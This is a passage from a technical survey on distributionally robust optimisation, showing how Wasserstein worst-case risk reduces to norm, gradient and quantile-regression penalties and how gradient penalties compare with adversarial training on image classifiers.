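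The argument needs at least one margin below 1. Suppose the only two examples have margins 1.5 and 2, with ‖θ‖* = 3 and c = 0.2. The penalty is 0.6, but the adversary must use most of its budget to bring the first margin down to 1 and can raise the loss only to 0.1. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2017), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, explain that the condition holds for every θ if no linear classifier separates the two classes perfectly. They also point out that the usual support vector machine penalises the squared Euclidean norm, which has no worst-case interpretation of its own but, with a suitable weight, selects the same model as the unsquared norm, much as in ridge regression.

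Xu and colleagues used the equivalence to give a new proof that support vector machines are consistent, and concluded that robustness is the reason these machines generalise well. The proof shows that robustness is sufficient for consistency, but not that the older explanations, based on stability or the complexity of the model class, are wrong.

### The identity for a type-1 ball

The adversary now chooses a distribution within type-1 Wasserstein distance ε of the sample, and may move features anywhere but may not change labels. The loss L(m) is a convex function of the margin m, and K is its steepest slope. K is 1 for the hinge loss and for the log-loss of logistic regression, L(m) = log(1 + e^(−m)), although the log-loss only approaches this slope as the margin goes to minus infinity.

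The upper bound follows from Kantorovich duality, by which the type-1 distance between two distributions is the largest difference between their expectations of a function with Lipschitz constant at most 1. The loss has Lipschitz constant at most K‖θ‖* in the features, so dividing it by K‖θ‖* gives such a function. No distribution in the ball can therefore raise the expected loss by more than εK‖θ‖*. This half of the proof does not use convexity.

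To approach the bound, the adversary picks any one of the N examples and splits off a fraction u of its mass. It moves this fraction a distance of Nε/u in the direction that lowers the margin fastest. (If L is steepest for large positive margins, it moves the other way.) Since the fraction has mass u/N, the average distance moved is ε, so the new distribution is in the ball. The margin of the moved mass falls by ‖θ‖*Nε/u. A convex function's average slope over a long enough path approaches its steepest slope in that direction, so as u shrinks to zero the expected loss rises by

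(u/N) · K · ‖θ‖*Nε/u = εK‖θ‖*.

Hence

worst-case risk = L̂(θ) + εK‖θ‖*

for all θ and ε. This is an exact identity, provided that the worst case means the least upper bound, which no single distribution may reach. The 2017 paper by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues proves it, together with a version for regression in which the outcome may move too and the norm is that of (θ, −1). In regression, K is 1 for absolute error and δ for the Huber loss, which is quadratic for errors up to δ and linear beyond. For squared error no finite K exists, and the type-1 worst case is infinite.

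A logistic regression with ‖θ‖* = 3 and a single training point at margin 0 has a loss of log 2 = 0.693. For a radius of 0.1, the identity gives a worst case of 0.993. The table shows how the adversary approaches this value, using the whole budget in every row.

| Share of the mass moved | Distance moved | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.1 | 0.854 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.929 |
| 1% | 10 | 0.986 |
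| 0.1% | 100 | 0.992 |

In a large sample the adversary can nearly reach the bound without splitting an example. If it moves one example with margin m a distance of Nε, its shortfall is at most log(1 + e^m)/N, which is 0.007 for m = 0 and N = 100. For the hinge loss, it reaches the bound exactly by moving examples whose margins are already below 1.

The penalty does not depend on the data. If the single point had a margin of 5, its loss would be 0.007 and a shift of 0.1 would add only 0.002, but the penalty would still be 0.3. As with squared error, the penalty gives outliers no more influence than they have under the loss alone. With absolute error or the Huber loss, a distant outcome therefore has only a bounded influence on the fit, although a point with extreme features can still have a strong one.

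### Logistic regression with doubtful labels

Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Logistic Regression*, had earlier proved the identity for the log-loss in a more general form that lets the adversary change labels. The transport distance for an example is the distance its features move, plus κ if its label flips. A flip turns the margin m into −m and raises the log-loss by m, because log(1 + e^m) − log(1 + e^(−m)) = m.

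The adversary therefore compares two ways of spending its budget. Moving features gains up to ‖θ‖* per unit of cost, and flipping a label gains m/κ. Flipping is better if m/‖θ‖* is greater than κ. The quantity m/‖θ‖* is the example's distance from the decision boundary, so the adversary flips the labels of correctly classified examples that lie more than κ from the boundary, starting with the most distant. In formula,

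worst-case risk = L̂(θ) + min over γ ≥ ‖θ‖* of { γε + (1/N) Σᵢ max(0, mᵢ − γκ) },

where γ is the price of a unit of budget. If the single point in the earlier example has margin 5 and κ = 1, a budget of 0.1 flips a tenth of its mass. The loss rises by 0.5, compared with 0.3 from moving features. The extra term discourages very confident predictions, and problems of this form remain convex and easy to solve.

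As κ grows, the adversary stops flipping labels, and the problem reduces to ordinary logistic regression with penalty ε‖θ‖*, so the penalty weight λ is the radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues interpret κ as trust in the labels and argue that an infinite κ is rarely justified. Their 2015 paper describes an infinite κ as the belief that labels are exact and that the features determine them. The claim about features is too strong, because the adversary may still move a positive and a negative example to the same point. But when κ is infinite, every distribution in the ball does have the same share of positive labels as the sample. If 52 of 100 training examples are positive and the true share is one half, no ball with infinite κ contains the true distribution P, whatever its radius.

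The guarantee on the true risk still holds, at least for a score without an intercept, because the loss depends on x and y only through the product yx. Wu, Li and Mao (2022), in *On Generalization and Regularization via Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, prove that as Q ranges over the ball, the distribution of yx ranges over a ball of the same radius around the sample distribution of yx. The guarantee therefore holds whenever the true distribution of yx lies in this second ball. They also prove the reduction to one dimension mentioned in the background section, in which the distribution of the margin ranges over a ball of radius ε‖θ‖*.

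In their 2015 experiments, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compared logistic regression without a penalty, with the norm penalty, and with κ = 1. On each of three medical and radar data sets, they trained on a random 60 per cent of the data and tested on the rest. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they trained on 1,000 images to tell two digits apart. The table gives averages over 100 trials. The tail loss is the conditional value-at-risk of the log-loss, which is the average of the largest log-losses on the test set.

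| Data set | Accuracy, no penalty | Accuracy, norm penalty | Accuracy, κ = 1 | Tail loss, no penalty | Tail loss, norm penalty | Tail loss, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ionosphere | 84.8% | 86.1% | 87.0% | 10.5 | 4.2 | 3.5 |
| Thoracic surgery | 82.7% | 83.1% | 83.8% | 3.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Breast cancer | 94.4% | 95.5% | 95.8% | 20.3 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| MNIST, 1 or 7 | 97.8% | 98.0% | 98.6% | 3.9 | 0.67 | 0.38 |
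| MNIST, 4 or 9 | 93.7% | 94.6% | 95.1% | 8.7 | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| MNIST, 5 or 6 | 94.9% | 95.7% | 96.7% | 14.1 | 1.35 | 0.84 |

The norm penalty accounts for most of the reduction in tail loss. Allowing label flips improves every entry further, but on the first three data sets the gain in accuracy is smaller than the standard deviation between trials. On Ionosphere, κ = 1 also gave good results over a wider range of radii, which makes tuning easier. The test examples came from the same source as the training examples, without added feature shifts or label corruption. The results are therefore evidence that the penalty reduces overfitting, but they do not test whether it protects against the perturbations in the theorem.

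In a simulation with ten features, the worst-case value was at least as large as the test loss in 95 per cent of runs at radii of about 0.2, 0.02 and 0.003 for 10, 100 and 1,000 training examples. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues treat this frequency as the probability that the ball contains P. The frequency is only an upper limit on that probability, because the bound can hold when P lies outside the ball. In another simulation, with 100 examples and true coefficients of length 1, a larger radius reduced the tail loss but raised the average loss. From a radius of about 0.1, the fitted coefficients were practically zero, so every predicted probability was one half.

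### Non-convex losses and general function classes

The second half of the proof used convexity to find a long path along which the loss increases at nearly its steepest slope. Without such a path, the penalised risk is only an upper bound on the worst-case risk. For a loss with a maximum value, such as the capped loss in the background section, this bound is far too high at large radii. The bound can also be loose for an unbounded loss, such as the regression loss |r| + sin r, where r is the residual and outcomes are fixed. The steepest slope of this loss is 2, so the penalty is 2ε‖θ‖*. But the loss never differs from |r| by more than 1, and the worst-case mean of |r| rises by only ε‖θ‖*. At a large radius, the penalty is therefore almost twice the actual increase in the worst-case mean loss.

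The same reasoning gives a lower bound on the worst-case risk of any loss. A convex function that lies below the loss satisfies the identity, and its worst-case risk is at most that of the loss. If the highest such function is close to the loss on the sample and has the same steepest slope, the Lipschitz penalty is nearly exact.

The misclassification loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so it jumps at the decision boundary and has no finite Lipschitz constant. The Lipschitz penalty is therefore infinite, but the worst-case error rate can still be small. To make the classifier err on an example, the adversary must either move it to the boundary or flip its label, which counts as a distance of κ. It starts with the examples that need the least distance. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues compute the worst-case error rate with a linear programme. For a classifier trained on the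 Ionosphere data set, a radius of about 0.05 gave an error-rate interval of 0 to 0.19, which contained the true value with 95 per cent confidence.

Cranko, Shi and colleagues (2020) extend the correspondence beyond linear scores in *Generalised Lipschitz Regularisation Equals Distributional Robustness*. Under very mild assumptions, they report a very general equality between Lipschitz regularisation and robustness over a set defined by transport cost. It covers universal approximators, which are families of functions rich enough to approximate practically any continuous function, and lets them tightly certify how robust a Lipschitz-regularised model is. The examples above show that the plain identity can't hold for every loss at every radius, so a theorem this general must restrict the loss or allow for a gap.

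Cranko and colleagues also develop and test ways to impose a Lipschitz penalty on kernel classifiers. For the Gaussian kernel of the background section, the feature-space distance between two inputs is √(2 − 2k(x, x′)), which is never more than |x − x′|, so a function's Lipschitz constant is at most its RKHS norm. If the loss has steepest slope 1, penalising ε times the RKHS norm therefore gives an upper bound on the worst-case risk over the type-1 ball. The bound can be loose, since a function may have a large RKHS norm without being steep anywhere.

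### Balls of higher order

In a type-p ball with p above 1, the adversary gains little from long moves. Moving a mass u a distance D uses uD^p of the allowed ε^p, so the adversary can move a mass of at most ε^p/D^p that far. The expected loss then rises by at most K‖θ‖*ε^p/D^(p−1), which goes to zero as D grows. The adversary has to make shorter moves, and its gain depends on the slope of the loss near the data.

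The gain is the same for every data set only if the loss is equally steep everywhere. Wu and colleagues show that, for a convex loss and any p above 1, the worst-case objective equals the empirical risk plus a constant times ε‖θ‖* for every centre, radius and set of allowed coefficients only if the loss is linear or has the form C|s − m| + b, where s is the score or residual. Absolute-error regression therefore has the same penalty for every p, but for the hinge loss, the log-loss and the Huber loss the equality does not hold in general once p exceeds 1.

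Some losses that grow faster have an identity of a different form. Raise a loss ℓ of bounded slope to the power p, the same power as the order of the ball. Wu and colleagues prove that

worst-case value of E_Q[ℓ^p] = ( (E_P̂[ℓ^p])^(1/p) + ε‖θ‖* )^p

if ℓ has one of four shapes:

- (s − m)₊, the part of s above a threshold m;
- (m − s)₊, the part below it;
- (|s − m| − c)₊, the absolute error beyond a tolerance c ≥ 0;
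- |s − m| + b with b > 0.

With p = 2, the third shape with zero tolerance becomes squared error, which gives the formula of Blanchet and colleagues. The second shape becomes the squared hinge loss. Suppose two examples have margins 0 and 2, with ‖θ‖* = 3 and ε = 0.1. The root mean squared hinge loss is 0.707 and the penalty ε‖θ‖* is 0.3, so the worst-case mean squared hinge loss is (0.707 + 0.3)² = 1.014. The adversary reaches it by moving the example at margin 0 by 0.141 and leaving the other unchanged.

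Wu and colleagues also prove that, for integer p above 1, no nonnegative convex loss of bounded slope obeys this formula except the four and their constant multiples. The theorem does not rule out other kinds of penalty. For a type-∞ ball, for instance, the adversary lowers every margin m by ε‖θ‖*. With the exponential loss e^(−m), which the classification method AdaBoost uses, this multiplies the empirical risk by e^(ε‖θ‖*).

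An additive penalty can also arise at every order p if the objective is not an expected loss. One version of support vector regression minimises the average of the largest absolute errors, say the largest 5 per cent. Its worst case adds a penalty of 0.05^(−1/p) ε times the norm of (θ, −1). The factor 0.05^(−1/p) is 20 for order 1, about 4.5 for order 2 and 1 for order ∞. The adversary can spend its whole budget on the 5 per cent of examples with the largest errors, and a higher order limits how much it gains by doing so.

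### Quantile regression and its intercept

Quantile regression predicts a level that the outcome stays below with probability τ, such as the stock a shop needs to meet demand on 90 per cent of days. Its check loss is τr if the residual r = y − θ·x − b is positive and (1 − τ)|r| if it is negative, where b is the intercept. At τ = 0.9, the loss for an outcome one unit above the prediction is nine times the loss for an outcome one unit below. Unless τ = 1/2, the two slopes differ, so the check loss fails Wu and colleagues' condition for p above 1. Zhang, Mao and Wang (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Quantile Regression*, found that an identity still holds after minimising over the intercept.

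The type-∞ ball shows how. Write h for ε times the dual norm of (θ, −1), the largest amount by which the adversary can change a residual. It either raises r by h or lowers it by h, whichever gives the larger loss. The result is

max{ τ(r + h), (1 − τ)(h − r) } = check loss at (r + (2τ − 1)h) + 2τ(1 − τ)h.

The worst-case loss is the original loss with a shifted residual, plus a constant. Raising the intercept by (2τ − 1)h cancels the shift, which leaves ordinary quantile regression with the penalty 2τ(1 − τ)h.

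For a general order, Zhang and colleagues prove that the robust problem has the same minimum value as quantile regression with the penalty c·h. The constant c is max{τ, 1 − τ} for p = 1. For p above 1, let q satisfy 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that q = 2 for p = 2 and q = 1 for p = ∞. Then

c = ( τ^q(1 − τ) + τ(1 − τ)^q )^(1/q),

and the robust intercept equals the penalised one plus (h/q)(τ^q − (1 − τ)^q)c^(1−q). The coefficients θ of the two problems agree. The table gives the values for τ = 0.9 and h = 0.3.

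| Order of the ball | Constant c | Penalty c·h | Addition to the intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.270 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.40 |
| ∞ | 0.18 | 0.054 | 0.24 |

For p = 2, the adversary raises the top tenth of the residuals by 3h and lowers the rest by h/3. At a fixed radius, as in the table, the order p changes the penalty and therefore the coefficients, as well as the intercept. Zhang and colleagues' statement that p affects only the intercept is true only if the penalty weight cε stays fixed.

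This match does not fit any of the four grades in the background section. The minimum values and the coefficients agree, but for p above 1 the intercepts differ unless τ = 1/2. Ordinary penalised quantile regression therefore gives the robust model's coefficients without the safety margin in its intercept. Zhang and colleagues also prove that, for p above 1, the check loss is, up to scaling and shifting, the only convex loss for which minimising over the intercept produces an additive penalty at every centre and radius.

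Their simulations suggest the correction helps in small samples. With 30 features, τ = 0.9 and p = 2, the intercept should be 6.41. The table gives the average estimates when the radius is 1/√N.

| Training examples | No penalty | Penalty only | Penalty and correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.20 | 4.44 | 7.21 |
| 100 | 5.11 | 5.40 | 7.63 |
| 200 | 6.00 | 6.12 | 7.73 |

At 100 examples the corrected intercept was slightly further from the truth than the penalised one, and at 200 it was much further. The corrected intercept still gave a lower test loss, because at this quantile the loss is far larger for a prediction that is too low than for one that is too high. This advantage was clear at 50 and 100 examples and narrowed at 200. Zhang and colleagues' formula for the difference in test loss implies that the correction helps if the penalised model's predictions are too low by at least the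 size of the correction. A large sample removes most of that bias, and the correction should then shrink with the radius. Their theoretical guarantee is no practical help in choosing the radius, because its constants are so large that, with 30 features and τ = 0.9, a radius of 0.1 would require more than 30 billion examples.

### An implausible worst case

The adversary in logistic regression approaches the bound by moving a vanishing share of the data to infinity. A hospital, for example, will never see patients with such extreme measurements, so a penalty derived from them may not describe any real protection.

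For some losses, much milder perturbations reach the same bound. If a fifth of the examples have margins below 1, an adversary with ε = 0.1 attains the full hinge-loss penalty by moving each of them by 0.5. With absolute error, it can attain the penalty by moving every example by ε. For the check loss at τ = 0.9 in a type-1 ball, Zhang and colleagues give a worst-case distribution that shifts only the points above the fitted quantile. These are about a tenth of the sample, so each moves by about 10ε. Several adversaries therefore produce the same norm penalty, and the most extreme may not be the relevant one. The objection that the bound requires extreme perturbations is stronger for the log-loss, which reaches its steepest slope only at infinity, and strongest when the model classifies all the data confidently.

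The analyst can also rule out impossible values, such as pixel intensities outside their known range or negative blood glucose concentrations. The adversary may then use only distributions on the permitted set. In the logistic example, the worst case is 0.986 if the point can move at most 10 units and 0.929 if it can move at most 1 unit, so the effective penalty falls from 0.300 to 0.293 and 0.236 respectively. The original formula is now only an upper bound, and the exact penalty depends on where the data lie within their range. For the hinge loss and other piecewise linear losses, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues reduce the restricted problem to a finite convex programme. For the log-loss, they describe the problem as intractable in general, although a decomposition algorithm can still handle it.

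Changing the transport cost is often simpler, because it can keep the penalty in closed form. Let θ = (3, −4), and let the cost of a move be the sum of the absolute changes in the two features. The dual norm is then the largest absolute coefficient, so the penalty is 4ε. The cost can differ between features, as the Lasso's budgets can. If the cost of changing the second feature is multiplied by four, its coefficient is divided by four in the dual norm, and the penalty falls to 3ε. A feature that cannot change has infinite cost and drops out of the penalty.

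Raising the order of the ball penalises long moves more heavily in every direction. For the single point at margin 0, the type-2 worst case is 0.854, the value in the first row of the earlier table, because the adversary does best by moving all the mass by 0.1. The increase is 0.161, about half the Lipschitz penalty of 0.300. For moves this short, the increase depends mainly on the slope at the data, and the slope of the log-loss at margin 0 is half its steepest slope.

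## Non-linear models: input-gradient penalties and adversarial training

A neural network may be very steep in places far from any data, and a penalty on its Lipschitz constant charges for that slope in full. If the adversary can make only short moves, the slope of the loss at the examples matters more, as the logistic example at the end of the last section showed. This suggests a penalty on the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. (Training normally uses the gradient with respect to the parameters. Here the parameters stay fixed while the input varies.)

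### The first-order expansion

Let gᵢ be the dual norm of the input gradient at example i. It is the rate at which the loss rises when the example moves in the worst direction. A short move of length tᵢ in that direction raises the loss by about gᵢtᵢ. A type-p ball allows any moves for which the average of tᵢ^p is at most ε^p. By Hölder's inequality, the largest possible average of gᵢtᵢ under this limit is ε times the q-th root of the average of gᵢ^q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1. Hence, for small ε,

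worst-case risk ≈ L̂(θ) + ε( (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ^q )^(1/q).

*Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning* (Gao, Chen and Kleywegt, 2017) proves that the error of this approximation vanishes faster than ε. To first order, the adversary's best choice is to make tᵢ proportional to gᵢ^(q−1). The table shows the result for four examples with slopes 1, 1, 1 and 5 and a radius of 0.1.

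| Order of the ball | Average of the slopes | Penalty | Move of the first three examples | Move of the steepest example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | Mean, 2.00 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 2 | Root mean square, 2.65 | 0.265 | 0.038 | 0.189 |
| 1 | Maximum, 5.00 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.400 |

A low order therefore penalises a few very sensitive examples, and a high order penalises typical examples. The difference can affect decisions. Fonseca and Junca (2025), in *Scenario-based Regularization*, construct a problem in which the type-1 and type-2 solutions have similar average costs on new data, but the type-2 solution has larger extreme losses.

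For p above 1, the theorem requires the gradient to change by at most h(z′)‖z − z′‖^κ between z′ and z, for some κ between 0 and 1. It also requires p to be at least 1 + κ and h to satisfy a moment condition. The neglected terms are then of order ε^(1+κ). In the simplest case, κ = 1 and h is a constant M, which limits the curvature of the loss. For p of at least 2, the expansion is then off by at most Mε²/2 in either direction, so adding Mε²/2 to the penalty gives an upper bound. For squared error in linear regression, M is 2‖θ‖*² and the correction is ε²‖θ‖*², which equals the term that the expansion omits from the type-2 formula in the section on linear regression.

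For p = 1, the expansion can fail at every radius on a fixed sample. In the logistic example at margin 0 from the last section, the gradient norm is 1.5, but the type-1 worst case rises by 3ε however small ε is. Gao and colleagues assume that the loss is Lipschitz and that the true distribution P has a continuous density. Under these assumptions, some example comes close to the steepest part of the loss as N grows, so the largest gradient in the sample approaches the Lipschitz constant.

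### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces each training example by the worst nearby input and minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ).

Gao and colleagues show that this average exactly equals the worst-case risk over the type-∞ ball, whether or not the loss is smooth. A type-∞ adversary may split an example and move the parts to different points within distance ε, but this never gives a higher risk than moving the whole example to whichever of those points has the highest loss.

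For a network, the inner maximum has no formula. The usual substitute is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several steps in input space to increase the loss and projects back onto the ball whenever a step leaves it. Each step needs a new input gradient, so K steps multiply training compute by roughly K, as Johnson and Rim (2026) note in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*. PGD may also miss the maximum, so in practice adversarial training minimises a lower bound on the worst-case risk, which does not guarantee robustness to stronger attacks.

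The gradient penalty uses the gradient of the loss at the original input instead of searching for the worst perturbation. Attacks on images usually limit the change in each pixel (an ℓ∞ limit), so the penalty is ε times the average ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) lies between the penalty and a full search. It moves every pixel by ε in the direction of the gradient's sign, then evaluates the actual loss at the new point.

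### The type-∞ adversary in linear regression

Linear regression with squared error allows an exact comparison. A type-∞ adversary adds ε‖θ‖* to the absolute value of every residual, so the worst-case risk is

(1/N) Σᵢ (|rᵢ| + ε‖θ‖*)².

For two examples with residuals 0 and 2, and ε‖θ‖* = 0.5, the type-∞ worst case is (0.5² + 2.5²)/2 = 3.25. The type-2 worst case is (√2 + 0.5)² ≈ 3.66, because that adversary does not move the perfectly fitted example and moves the other by 1.41ε. The first-order expansions give 3.00 and 3.41, each 0.25 too low.

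If the moves obey an ℓ∞ limit, this is the problem with an error of up to c in every entry of X, for which Bertsimas and Copenhaver showed that no norm penalty gives the worst-case loss in general. The two problems can still have the same minimiser. Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, work out when this happens. Multiplying out the squares gives

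MSE(θ) + 2ε‖θ‖* · (mean of |rᵢ|) + ε²‖θ‖*².

The mean absolute residual normally depends on θ. But if the outcomes are positive, the features have mean zero, and the coefficients are so small that no prediction exceeds its outcome, then all residuals are nonnegative and their mean is the mean outcome. The added terms then depend on θ only through ‖θ‖*, so the solution is also a Lasso solution for some λ if the moves obey an ℓ∞ limit, and a ridge solution if they obey an ℓ2 limit. These conditions are restrictive, partly because the model has no intercept, which leaves the average outcome in the residuals. Ribeiro and colleagues find an approximate match more generally when the features are symmetric around zero. On data from 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the coefficients from ℓ∞ adversarial training and from the Lasso followed almost the same paths as the penalty changed.

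The methods differ most when there are more features than examples, so that many models fit the training data perfectly. Adversarial training selects exactly the perfect fit with the smallest norm at every radius ε up to a positive threshold, while ridge regression reaches it only in the limit as λ goes to zero. With a single example of outcome 1 and a feature vector of length 1, the adversarial problem reduces to minimising |1 − a| + ε|a|, where a is the coefficient along that vector. The solution is a = 1 for ε below 1 and a = 0 for ε above 1. Ridge regression gives a = 1/(1 + λ), which shrinks gradually as λ grows.

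With N examples, let αᵢ be the rate at which the smallest possible norm falls if the model may miss outcome i by a little. A miss of size |r| adds |r|/N to the mean absolute residual and saves at most ε|αᵢ||r| on the norm. A perfect fit is therefore optimal as long as

ε ≤ 1/(N · maxᵢ |αᵢ|).

In a simulation with 60 examples and 200 features, Ribeiro and colleagues found that the training error dropped abruptly to zero at this threshold. So a model trained against an adversary can still fit all the noise in its outcomes. All coefficients become zero once ε reaches ‖Xᵀy‖/‖y‖₁, where the numerator uses the same norm that measures the adversary's moves.

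For ℓ∞ perturbations, Ribeiro and colleagues also bound the prediction error at a radius of order √(log d/N). This radius does not depend on the noise level, a property adversarial training shares with the square-root Lasso. For large N, the radius exceeds the threshold below which the model fits the training data perfectly, so the model leaves some of the noise unfitted.

A sequel, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025), extends the formula to kernel methods by letting the adversary move an input's representation in the kernel's Hilbert space by up to ε. The worst-case squared error for a function f is then (|y − f(x)| + ε‖f‖)², where ‖f‖ is the RKHS norm. Most moves in that space do not correspond to any change in the input, so the formula is an upper bound on the effect of real input perturbations. With the Gaussian kernel from the background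 section, the bound covers all input perturbations of length up to ε. The default radius, which needs no estimate of the noise, often performed about as well as kernel ridge regression with a cross-validated penalty.

### How closely training with the penalty follows adversarial training

The results so far compare final solutions. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, analyses the whole course of adversarial training for linear models on Gaussian data, using stochastic gradient descent with a fresh example at each step. For squared error, he proves that the risk evolves, up to constants that do not depend on the dimension, as in ridge regression with a penalty and learning rate that adapt during training. If the process converges, its limit is the solution of a ridge regression.

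The adaptive penalty can be calculated from the formula above. Let s be the root mean squared residual. For Gaussian residuals the mean absolute residual is about 0.8s, so the adversarial objective is s² + 1.6εs‖θ‖₂ + ε²‖θ‖₂². Its gradient points in the same direction as that of s² + λ‖θ‖₂² with

λ = (ε² + 0.8εs/‖θ‖₂) / (1 + 0.8ε‖θ‖₂/s).

The gradient penalty keeps only the middle term of the objective, so its λ lacks the ε² in the numerator. The table compares the two for ‖θ‖₂ = 2 and ε = 0.1.

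| Root mean squared residual s | λ, adversarial training | λ, gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.043 | 0.034 |
| 0.1 | 0.0054 | 0.0015 |

The penalty closely approximates adversarial training when the residuals are much larger than ε‖θ‖₂, but the approximation worsens as the model fits the data better. At a perfect fit, every input gradient of the squared error is zero, so the penalty is also zero, although the adversary can still raise the risk by ε²‖θ‖₂². If many models fit the data perfectly, the penalty therefore does not favour the one with the smallest norm.

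Sabelli also proves that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the adversarial solution, whereas one does in ordinary least squares without noise. The gradient from each example vanishes at the solution of the ordinary problem, but under attack each example still has a residual of at least ε‖θ‖₂, so the steps remain noisy. The theorems cover single-index models, in which the prediction depends on one linear combination of the features, and do not extend to deep networks.

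### Setting a price in place of a radius

For deep networks, Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2018) proposed a method with a guarantee in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*. It starts from the duality that Blanchet and colleagues used for linear regression, which Gao and colleagues state for general losses. For a type-2 ball with Euclidean distance and fixed labels,

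worst-case risk = min over γ ≥ 0 of { γε² + (1/N) Σᵢ max over x of [ ℓ(θ; x, yᵢ) − γ‖x − xᵢ‖² ] }.

Sinha and colleagues fix the multiplier γ, rather than fixing ε and searching for γ, and train the network to minimise the average of the inner maxima.

A large penalty γ makes the inner problem easy to solve. If the curvature of the loss is at most M in every direction, subtracting γ‖x − xᵢ‖² lowers the curvature by 2γ. When γ is above M/2, the penalised loss is strictly concave, so it has a single peak, which gradient ascent reliably finds. (In linear regression M/2 is ‖θ‖*², the value that γ had to exceed there.) ReLU networks have no such bound M, because the slope of a ReLU unit jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, but smooth activation functions avoid this problem.

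The certificate follows from the same formula. The worst-case risk is a minimum over γ, so for any fixed γ, γε² plus the average of the maxima is an upper bound at every radius ε. For γ above M/2, the bound is exact when ε² equals the average squared distance that the examples moved, so the user can calculate this radius after training. Covering the true distribution requires a further term for sampling error.

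The drawback of a large γ is a small certified radius. At the peak of the penalised loss, the slope of the original loss equals 2γ times the distance moved, so for γ above M/2 no example moves further than that slope divided by M. If slopes are at most 1 and the curvature limit M is 10, every move is shorter than 0.1. Sinha and colleagues reported that, for imperceptibly small perturbations, their method matched or outperformed heuristic forms of adversarial training.

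### Gradient penalties on image networks

Early tests found the gradient penalty to be somewhat weaker than adversarial training but much cheaper. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, penalised the squared gradient norm. At ε = 2/255 and 8/255, adversarial training was about 5 per cent more robust than their best models but took more than twice as long. (Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so 2/255 allows a change of two steps in each.)

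Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, repeated the comparison on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a Swin Transformer, a modern image network. They trained one model with a penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient at unperturbed images, and another by adversarial training with three PGD steps at ε = 4/255. They tested both with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, some of which use no gradients. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly.

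| Training | No attack | ε = 1/255 | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8 | 72.0 | 66.2 | 51.6 | 1.85 |
| Adversarial, three PGD steps | 77.2 | 72.5 | 67.4 | 56.1 | 2.94 |

The gap grew from 0.4 to 4.5 points as ε rose. It might have been larger at the two smaller values of ε if the competing method had been trained for them. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap widened further at larger ε but stayed below 10 points up to ε = 32/255.

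Relative to the loss, the penalty in this experiment has 1.5 times the weight that the expansion gives for a radius of 4/255, which is the weight for a radius of 6/255. Raising the factor from 1.5 to about 2.3 increased accuracy under attack to 52.5 per cent and reduced accuracy without attack to about 76 per cent. A larger weight can therefore compensate for some of the linear approximation's error, but the tuned λ no longer equals the radius that the network withstands.

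Earlier work had found the penalty less effective on large data sets, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trace this to the activation function. They replaced the ReLU units in a ResNet-50, an older type of network, with GeLU, a smooth alternative. The next table gives the accuracy of each version, with the attack again at 4/255.

| Training | Activation | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
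| Gradient penalty | ReLU | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| Gradient penalty | GeLU | 60.3 | 30.0 |
| Adversarial | ReLU | 59.5 | 31.6 |
| Adversarial | GeLU | 59.3 | 32.6 |

Smoothness matters far more for the penalty than for adversarial training. This agrees with the theory, because the expansion requires a smoothly varying gradient but the identity for the type-∞ ball does not. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the failure to optimisation. In their account, the penalty on a ReLU network is not differentiable everywhere, so gradient descent is not guaranteed to reduce it. They also found that training could collapse, even with smooth activations, if the initial learning rate was too high.

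Johnson and Rim tested a related penalty for ReLU networks, which are linear, apart from a constant, on each region of inputs that activate the same units. They used the pattern of active units to find a few directions to which the network is especially sensitive, and penalised its response along them without calculating an input gradient. On MNIST, removing these directions from adversarial perturbations reduced their success rate from 28.0 to 9.2 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it only to 25.4 per cent. Networks trained with the penalty were as robust as networks trained adversarially with 40 PGD steps for perturbations of up to 1.2 per cent of the image's Euclidean length, and as robust as those trained with three steps for perturbations of up to 2 per cent. Adversarial training was better against larger perturbations, which Johnson and Rim attribute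 to these perturbations leaving the region that the penalty describes.

### Curvature and small gradients at the data points

Curvature is one of two related causes of the penalty's weakness at larger radii. If the loss has slope g and curvature c in the worst direction, a move of length ε raises it by about gε + cε²/2, and the penalty includes only the first term. With g = 1 and c = 10, the penalty omits about 5 per cent of the increase at ε = 0.01 and a third of it at ε = 0.1. Training with the penalty can make the approximation worse, because it reduces g but need not reduce c. If g falls to 0.1 while c stays at 10, the penalty at ε = 0.1 is 0.01, while the actual increase is 0.06.

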